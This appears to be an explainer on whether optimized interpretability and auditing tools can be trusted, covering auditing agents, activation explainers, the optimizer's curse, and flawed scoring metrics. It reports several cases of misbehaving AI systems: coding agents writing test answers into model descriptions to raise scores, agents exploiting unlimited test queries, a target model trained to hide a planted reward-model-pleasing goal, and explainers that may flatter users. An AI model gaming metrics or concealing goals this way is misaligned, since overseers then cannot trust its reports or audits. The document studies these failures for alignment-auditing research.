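# Can the outputs of optimized interpretability tools be trusted?

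## What are automated interpretability tools, and what is each one optimized for?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Automated interpretability uses other AI systems to do part of this work. Language models describe the model's internal parts, and agents choose and run experiments on it. Safety researchers use these tools in alignment audits, which are systematic searches for hidden or unwanted tendencies in a model, often before its release. The model under study is called the target model. In this field, an explanation is a statement in ordinary language about what some part or state of the target model represents or does.

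One audit at Anthropic shows how many AI systems can be involved between the target model and the final verdict. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an auditing agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted behaviour, which researchers had trained into it so that they could check the agent's answer. The target came from an earlier Anthropic exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which teams of researchers tried to find the model's goal without being told what it was. The goal was to do whatever a reward model (the system that grades a language model's answers during training) would score highly. Researchers had trained the target on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward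 models. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt and a set of tools. In a typical successful run, it got the target to show one of the 52 biases, adding chocolate to a recipe. It then applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models, one of which turns the target's internal state into text. Some of the resulting texts described the chocolate as a case of "known reward model biases", and the agent based its report on them. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the report against a rubric. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. The researchers knew the answer, so they could tell which runs had succeeded. In an audit of a real product, nobody knows the answer, and the auditor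 has to decide how much to believe a report that one model based on another model's text.

Researchers accept this arrangement because there is too much to read. *Automating interpretability with agents* notes that a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting a model's internal state into separate parts, yields hundreds of thousands of parts per layer. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimated that using an open model to explain 1.5 million such parts of GPT-2, a small older model, would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier automated methods. In audits, researcher time is scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that a person who has solved one of these planted-behaviour exercises cannot attempt it afresh, whereas experimenters can start any number of agents from the same state. The tools also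 add to the reading. An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each internal state, so a transcript of ten thousand tokens would produce about five million tokens of explanation.

By 2026 these tools were in practical use. Anthropic used auditing agents on Claude 4 in 2025 and NLAs in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores machine-written explanations for the parts of several open models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count automation among the field's six main research orientations, but insist that it cannot replace human judgement where the stakes are high.

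### The parts of a model that the tools describe

A language model splits text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of processing stages called layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation.

Attention heads in each layer move information from one token's position to another's. For example, a model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Munigety ran GPT-2 on pairs of such sentences that differed only in the names, and copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. Copying head 9 of layer 9 alone fully restored the model's preference for the right name. That head belongs to a circuit, a set of components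 and connections that together perform one task. In this circuit, some heads suppress the name that occurs twice, and others, in layers 9 and 10, move the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

Individual neurons are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An alternative is to use the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and the total size of the entries, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in the space of activations. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B that becomes active on text about the Dart programming language.

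A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that tells a patient to go to hospital but backs down as soon as the patient objects. To correct this, an engineer collects pairs of texts in which the speaker stands by an assessment in one and gives way in the other, then averages the difference between the model's activations on the two. Adding that average to the chatbot's activations as it writes should make it more likely to stand by its advice.

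### Four families of tool

In the oldest family of tools, a language model explains a feature by reading passages on which it is strongly active and writing a sentence about what they have in common. For example, the model might write that the feature responds to Python code for reading and writing files. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 do this for the neurons of GPT-2, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the method to millions of SAE features.

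A scorer, usually another language model, then grades the explanation. In simulation, the scorer uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. In detection, it judges whether a passage contains what the explanation describes. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that simple rules can do well on some of these tests without access to the explanation. Such a rule is a shortcut, which is a way to score well on a metric without having the property the metric is meant to measure.

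A second family consists of models trained to describe activations directly. Researchers insert an activation into such a model as though it were a word, and the model writes about it. One such model, an activation oracle, answers questions about the activation, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, if a prompt tells an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, they can take an activation from the conversation and train the oracle to answer that the assistant is raising that topic.

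An NLA trains two models without such answers. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both train on how closely the reconstruction matches the original. The usual measure is variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable, or even to relate to the activation's content. Readability comes from an initial round of training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and from a penalty that limits drift from that starting point.

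Steering becomes an optimized tool when a system learns the intervention. A plain steering vector is only the result of a subtraction. HyperSteer trains a language model to turn a written instruction into a steering vector, and a steering policy learns which intervention to apply, when and how strongly. Auditors steer a target model to try to reveal what it otherwise conceals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, and computed one steering vector from honest and dishonest answers and another from response openings that did or did not draw out a confession.

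Agents that design experiments can call all of these as tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent that decides what to test next with a one-pass system. In the one-pass system, the researchers choose the experiments beforehand, running every available tool on ten prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 only writes up the results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes an explanation of a feature, builds adversarial test cases against it and revises it. Auditing agents investigate a model's behaviour in the same way. One of Anthropic's auditing agents used interpretability tools to guess that its target model recommended bottled water too often, then checked.

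| Family | Input | Output | Rewarded or selected for | What the user wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written feature explanations | Passages on which a feature is active, or the feature's direction | A sentence about the feature | How well a scorer predicts the feature's activity from the sentence, or how strongly text that fits the sentence activates the feature | What the feature represents and what it does |
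| Models trained to describe activations | An activation, and for an oracle a question | An answer or a free description | Oracle: agreement with known answers. NLA: accuracy of the rebuilt activation | What the target model represents at that moment, including what it does not say |
| Learned steering | A description or examples of a behaviour | A change to the activations | Outputs that show the wanted behaviour | Whether the target model already had that tendency, and what drives it |
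| Agents that design experiments | A target model, tools and a task | A report | A grader's judgement that the report matches a planted behaviour or a published finding | Which mechanism or behaviour the target model really has |

In no row do the last two columns coincide.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately describes what happens inside the target model. Many explanations are both, but a reader can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

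The Dart feature shows that a sensible-sounding explanation can fail a simple test. Neuronpedia's stored explanation for it was about coding syntax and web development, which anyone glancing at a few snippets of Dart might accept. He and colleagues had a language model write text to fit that explanation, a sentence about buttons in an HTML template, and the feature's activation stayed at 0. Text that fitted their own tool's explanation, which named Dart and its core library, raised the activation to 135.54, well above the feature's recorded maximum of about 80.6. Because the example comes from the developers of the tool that did better, it is weak evidence of how often the stored explanations are wrong.

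A label can also accurately describe when a feature is active but misdescribe what it does. A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, compared two features, close relatives of SAE features, that both responded to the word "green" and had similar layers and top examples. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The label "this feature makes the model say green" is therefore plausible for both features but faithful to only one. Munigety found the same gap in GPT-2, where switching off fifteen features that each responded to a particular name left the model correct on 98% of the test sentences.

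Models that write freely can also confabulate, producing fluent, specific claims that the evidence given to the tool does not support. One NLA explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that did not contain it. A reader can catch that error by checking the prompt, but a false claim about the target model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

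In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging the quality of an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when the model has made a mistake. By that standard, an explanation that leads a doctor to trust a wrong diagnosis has failed, even if it reads well.

### Four sources of optimization pressure

A tool is under optimization pressure whenever a process favours outputs that score better on some measure. The most direct source of this pressure is training on the metric itself. For example, in the open-model NLAs, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that allow a better reconstruction of that activation more likely.

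Picking the best-scoring candidate exerts optimization pressure without changing any model's weights. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported higher scores after GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's activity. SAEExplainer combines selection with training. It samples several explanations of a feature, has another model write texts to fit each one, and scores each explanation by the highest activation among its texts, so one text that happens to activate the feature strongly is enough for a high score. The top-scoring explanation then becomes the preferred example in the next round of training.

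Developers also optimize a tool, even without training anything, when they adjust its prompts, layers or thresholds and keep what works best on a benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their auditing tools on 12 models they had set aside for this purpose. Full agent runs were too expensive for every design decision, so they used cheaper proxy scores for whether a tool's output was informative about the planted behaviour. Anthropic reports that in its 2025 work on auditing agents, it used the same hidden-goal exercise to develop and test the investigator agent, so the success rate may overstate the agent's ability.

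The last source is the general-purpose model's tendency to produce convincing answers, which doesn't depend on an interpretability metric. The agent in *AuditBench* is Claude Haiku 4.5 with a system prompt, and the auditor in the hidden-goal case was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a different system prompt. Neither experiment trained its agent to audit. But general training rewards answers that people and graders rate highly, and Barez and colleagues warn that language models may report positive results selectively or shape an explanation to what they infer the user would like to hear. The task can encourage this too. In *AuditBench*, the agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and must then give ten predictions, even if it has good evidence for only one behaviour or none. The run counts as a success if any of the predictions is right.

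These pressures call for different checks. Testing on new models can expose a tool that its developers fitted too closely to the old ones, but a model that has a habit of sounding convincing will keep that habit in every new test. Several pressures can also affect a single audit. In the hidden-goal case, reinforcement learning had shaped the verbalizer, the agent had whatever habits its general training had left, and the researchers had adjusted the grader's rubric until the grader's marks agreed with their own on 22 reports.

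## How can optimization raise an explanation's score without making it truer?

Suppose a tool writes 100 explanations of the same feature, scores them and keeps the best. The winning score will usually be too high, even if no part of the process is designed to inflate it. An explanation's score depends partly on how true it is and partly on luck, such as an easy set of test passages or wording that suits the scorer. The top explanation is probably both truer and luckier than average.

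*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options of uncertain value. In one of its examples, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option expects a value of 0.85 but gets zero. The bias comes from picking the highest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased by itself.

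### The arithmetic of picking a winner

The effect is easy to calculate if we simplify by treating an explanation's truth as a single number. In this model, the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score is its true value plus an error that has the same variance and is independent of the true value.

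The true values and errors are independent, so their variances add, giving the scores a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate this figure for n draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 2.50 for n = 100. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for the exact value. The best of the 100 scores is therefore about 1.41 × 2.5, or 3.5. Truth and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that score is error, and the top-scoring explanation's true value is only about 1.8.

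If the error instead has four times the variance of the truth, the scores have a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, and the best of 100 scores is about 5.6. Truth accounts for only a fifth of the variance, so the winner's true value is about 1.1. The winning score is higher than with the less noisy scorer, but the winning explanation is less true.

| Number of candidates | Winning score, error variance 1 | Winner's true value | Winning score, error variance 4 | Winner's true value |
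|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Selection still helps here, since the winner's true value is well above the average candidate's value of 0 in every row. The mistake is to treat the winning score as the true value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which adjusts each estimate according to how much all the values vary. In the example above, the adjustment would multiply every score by a half, or by a fifth with the noisier scorer. But to make this correction, an auditor needs to know how large the scorer's errors are, and measuring them requires cases where somebody already knows the truth.

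Scoring the top-scoring explanation again on new test passages is a simpler remedy, but it only removes errors that vary with the passages. If the scorer overrates long explanations, it will overrate a long one on every set of passages.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues found both kinds of error in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents could submit predictions on the test data for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix the random parts of training), used the one that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Much of the improvement from this procedure is luck and would disappear on fresh test data. On mathematics problems, the agents also noticed that the most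 frequent answer to a problem was often the right one. This had nothing to do with learning from a weak model, but tricks of this kind still worked on separate test problems from a different source, which the researchers used to check whether results would generalize.

A shortcut of this sort can make a longer search worse than a short one. Suppose, as before, that truth and error have equal variance, and that one explanation in a hundred contains a shortcut that adds 10 points to its score, regardless of how true it is. Among 10 candidates, a shortcut rarely turns up, and the winner's true value averages about 1.0. Among 100 candidates, at least one usually has a shortcut, and a candidate with a shortcut wins. The winner's average true value falls to about 0.8, while its score goes up.

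### Learning what a person would believe

Training can also produce a tool that answers correctly where people can check and incorrectly elsewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or interferes with the camera could produce a video that looks just as good as one in which the diamond is safe.

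To predict the video in those cases, the model has to represent the interference somewhere in its internal state. The designers therefore add a reporter, which uses that internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people can't tell what happened.

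Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the model's internal state into human terms. If the model represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the planned actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person would conclude from them and reports that.

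In the training cases, people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces them. The difference becomes apparent only when a plan is too complicated for people to follow, which is when the owner most needs a second opinion. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe.

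An activation oracle is in much the same position as the reporter, since the answers it learns from are often obvious from the prompt. It could score well by reading the target model's state, or by working out roughly what the text said and answering as a reader of the text would. The two methods can give different answers about things the text doesn't show, which are what an auditor wants to ask about.

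Several promising fixes have counterexamples. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes, since a human simulator's answers don't depend on what the model privately represents. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without describing it. For the same reason, showing that an oracle's answers change with the activation doesn't show that the oracle reads the activation correctly.

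Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, and they don't estimate how common such situations are. They think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the model has already worked out what is going on and translation may be the most natural way to use that work. Which reporter training produces depends largely on which is easier to learn. Interpretability tools built from language models give some reason to worry about the human simulator, since language models are trained mainly to predict what people would write. Neither reporter has to intend to deceive, though a model that writes explanations could also mislead on purpose.

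### When an explanation can fit almost anything

A tool that uses the target model's internal state may still have learned to read it in a way that fits the test cases and little else. Work on causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, shows how easily this can happen when the way of reading the state is flexible.

Munigety had GPT-2 complete the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. One simple algorithm for this task checks the order of the names, then gives the second name if the order is Mary, John, Mary and the first name if it is Mary, John, John. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a function that picks out the part of an activation that supposedly holds the name order. They copy that part from one run into another, as Munigety did with attention heads, and check whether the network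 now gives the answer that the algorithm would give. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does. In a common version of the method, gradient descent trains the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, so the map is itself an optimized tool.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on how complicated the map may be, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that together meet five conditions:

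- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real models, but acknowledge exceptions to the second and third. The result makes sense because, if a layer still contains the whole input, a sufficiently powerful map can itself compute the algorithm's output and choose an activation that makes the network produce it. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

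Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to complete the sentences. With a non-linear map, however, the simple algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size, even untrained ones with random weights. A perfect score on this test therefore does not show that a network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

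Two of Sutter and colleagues' results suggest ways to limit the problem. The maps did well on new test sentences that used familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in training. Changing the test material can therefore expose a bad fit that ordinary held-out examples miss. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, also tracked the 410-million-parameter model's real ability much more closely, and neared perfect accuracy only once it was fully trained. Yet they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, and other work suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose between a simple map that might miss structure in the model and a complicated one that might produce structure the model lacks.

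The theorem doesn't apply directly to an activation oracle or an NLA's verbalizer, which produce text instead of moving parts of activations around. But these tools are themselves language models, so they are flexible enough that they might perform the computation they are supposed to report. For instance, an NLA's two models could learn to use a false description that still allows a good reconstruction.

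*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations can pass the same test. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data determine a single value for it. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first".

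The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. An interpretation of a circuit is a consistent way to assign a logical operation to every neuron. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also took two of the 56 XOR algorithms on their list and searched the network for places where each could be running. They found 159 places that passed the intervention test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

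Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks didn't clearly reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

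Researchers disagree about whether this matters. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be enough. It isn't enough for an alignment audit, because two explanations that agree on every tested prompt can still imply different behavior on an untested one. If one explanation is that the model flatters all users and the other is that it flatters only users it takes to be its developers, the auditor needs to know which is right. When a search finds one explanation with a perfect score, that score doesn't show how many other explanations would have scored the same.

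### Agents that wrote the answers into the description

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) observed a more blatant shortcut in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*. They asked coding agents to design statistical models that are easy for a language model to understand. Each statistical model predicts one column of a data table from the others and can print a text description of itself, such as an equation or a decision tree.

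Singh and colleagues scored a description by giving it to GPT-4o with a question about the model's behaviour, such as what the model would predict for a given input or what input would lead to a given prediction. The interpretability score was the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly from the description alone. The agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrote the models to improve both this score and the models' predictive accuracy on 65 datasets. The agents worked with 43 development tests, while Singh and colleagues kept another 157 for a final check.

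The agents were told not to simply write out the answers to the tests, but some of the resulting models still scored high on the development tests and substantially lower on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that the printed descriptions often contained answers to the development questions. The clearest cases came from Codex at its highest reasoning setting. Singh and colleagues show the gap in scores on a scatter plot but give no individual scores for these models.

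Among the other models, development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65 across 228 points, so development scores account for about two-fifths of the variation in held-out scores (0.65² ≈ 0.42). This calculation leaves out the models with the most suspicious gaps, so the link across all models is probably weaker. Still, many of the gains were real. The highest-scoring of the ten models that Singh and colleagues selected for release passed 80% of the held-out tests, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression, the best existing method.

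They also checked whether the scores depended on GPT-4o. For 41 models from one of the Claude runs, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was stricter, often because it declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. This is useful evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular scorer, but using a second scorer doesn't guard against recited answers, because any competent reader can copy an answer printed in the description. New questions revealed the recitation because the descriptions didn't contain their answers.

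The held-out tests also missed some inaccuracies. One of the ten models, HingeEBM, passed 71% of them with a description that leaves out part of the model. HingeEBM fits a simple equation and, if enough error remains, adds a more complicated component to correct it. The description includes only a simplified version of the equation. In an example from the paper, an input called x2 has a slope of 1.5 when it is positive and 0.3 when it is negative, but the description gives a single slope of about 1.54. At x2 = −2, the input contributes −0.6, but a reader using the printed slope would calculate about −3.1. The description also lists the fitting method as ridge regression, when the model uses lasso.

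Singh and colleagues treat the split between a simple display and a more accurate hidden predictor as a design pattern, and eight of the ten models optimize the display separately from the predictor. The tests can miss the difference between the two because many questions are about simple data, for which the displayed equation is nearly right. The correct answers to some questions also come from the formula that generated the data rather than from the fitted model, so a description that is true of the data can pass those questions even if it is wrong about the model.

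### When optimization helps

The models from the same project also improved the performance of data-analysis agents. Singh and colleagues gave the ten models to agents working on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets with expert analyses. Average scores rose by about 8% for Codex, which was already doing well, and by about 73% for GitHub Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pointing the agents to existing interpretability packages changed their scores by less than 4%, so a prompt recommending a package doesn't account for the whole improvement. GPT-4o judged the agents' work and had also scored the models' descriptions during the search, so the judging may have favoured the kind of output that the search had selected for.

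Optimization is useful as long as the metric and the goal agree across everything the search explores. An agent that makes an equation shorter and clearer helps GPT-4o answer more of both the development questions and the new ones, so the score and the description's usefulness rise together, but an agent that prints the development answers raises only the score. Testing the metric on ordinary candidates may miss this problem, because the strongest search finds unusual ones. A metric that worked well for a weak searcher may therefore fail for a stronger one. The Codex results fit this pattern, but Singh and colleagues did only one run at that setting and found large differences between repeated runs, so their results don't establish that the extra reasoning caused the cheating.

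The work by Wen and colleagues shows that real gains may transfer only partly to new settings. Their score ran from 0, for no improvement on the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, but they could query the test data without limit, so some of that score may be due to luck. The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding problems, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on predictions that the strong model could make without training, and those were much worse for code. When the team tried another of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production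 training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

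## Do the scores of written feature explanations show that the explanations are true?

A written explanation of a feature gets a high score if a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. A high score is some evidence that the explanation is true, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the test passages. Some published tests contain clues that let a simple rule that doesn't use the explanation predict better than the language model.

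### How the scoring works

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses a typical pipeline for generating and scoring explanations. The researchers ran the target model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages with the active tokens highlighted and asked it for an explanation. A scorer then tested the explanation on other passages.

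The choice of passages affects the explanation before it is scored. Explanations based only on the most strongly activating passages were concise and specific, but often missed what the feature did at lower activation strengths. When the passages covered the range of strengths evenly, some explanations became too broad to mean much.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the feature's real activation on each token, a, and the scorer's prediction, p, with the tokens of all the test passages pooled together:

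r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the average activation and the average prediction. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

Detection and fuzzing instead ask yes-or-no questions, about a whole passage or about its marked tokens. The usual measure is balanced accuracy:

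BA = ½ × (share of active passages answered "yes" + share of inactive passages answered "no")

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. Neuronpedia's tests, for example, have 20 active passages and five inactive ones, so a scorer that always answers "yes" would be right 80% of the time.

A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages, so a small random sample would rarely include one where it is active. Simulation tests therefore usually combine a feature's top-activating passages with some random ones, a practice that began with OpenAI's work on GPT-2.

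### Explanations that are too broad

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that leaves out this condition is wrong, yet it can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose "stop" appears five times in a test set of 100 tokens, always after "don't", and the feature is equally active each time. A scorer given the explanation "the word 'stop'" picks out exactly those five tokens, for a correlation of 1. If five of the other 95 tokens were "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, the correlation would fall to 0.69. But top-activating passages mostly contain uses of "stop" that activate the feature, and a handful of random passages probably won't contain "stop" at all.

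*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) calculates how easily a test can miss such an error. Its example is a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five random passages per neuron. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 0.5%.

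They then measured the errors in 300 of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, a language model wrote examples that fitted it, and they searched a large body of text for other examples that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the fitting examples activated the neuron, and only 50% of the activating examples fitted the explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not perform better on the new examples (the correlation was −0.1).

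Those explanations are from 2023, and newer explainers and SAE features may well do better, but the mix of passages is still a problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reported significantly lower scores on random passages alone than on the usual mixture, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring formulas in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took correct labels for which inputs contain a concept and damaged them in two ways. Deleting half of the labels imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that is active on all cats. Adding as many false labels as there are true ones imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that is active only on dogs. A sound formula should score both damaged sets lower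 than the correct labels.

Only five of the 18 formulas passed both tests. Pearson correlation was one of them, but only if the inputs were a random sample. With a random sample, the extra labels lowered the score for 99.9% of neurons, but when half of the inputs were top-activating ones, they lowered it for only 60%. Balanced accuracy also failed, because its score fell noticeably for only 54% of neurons.

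Balanced accuracy fails because most features are rare. Suppose a feature is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, and its explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the passages that fit the explanation don't activate the feature, but a scorer that follows the explanation is right about all 10 active passages and 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the formulas on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how reliably each formula scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale from about 0 for random guessing to 1. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but fell to 0.66 when calculated on top-activating and random inputs. They regard their two tests as minimum requirements for a formula, so passing them isn't enough to make its scores trustworthy.

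Scores based on newly written text, such as those that train SAEExplainer, tend to have the opposite bias. If a neuron is active on all pets, text about dogs will activate it, so the explanation "dogs" can score as well as "pets".

### Scoring without reading the explanation

Chen found that the way a test is built can give away the answers, which is a more basic flaw. Chen measured this with explanation-free rules, which ignore both the explanation and the words of the passage and use only things like a token's position or which tokens are marked.

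Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The software had cut each active passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was on the central token in 91.3% of cases. The marks on active passages therefore almost always included the central token, while the marks the software put on inactive passages almost never did. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had scored these runs averaged 0.838.

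The number of marks is another clue to whether a passage is active. On active passages, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. On inactive passages, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average active passage, so inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that answers "yes" unless a passage has the number of marks given to inactive passages scored 0.969.

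Chen gives an upper limit on what any rule that looks only at the marks can achieve:

BA ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the distribution of marks differs between active and inactive passages. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible patterns of marks. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no pattern occurs in both.

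For example, suppose that the numbers of marks have these probabilities:

| Number of marks | Active passages | Inactive passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | 60 points |

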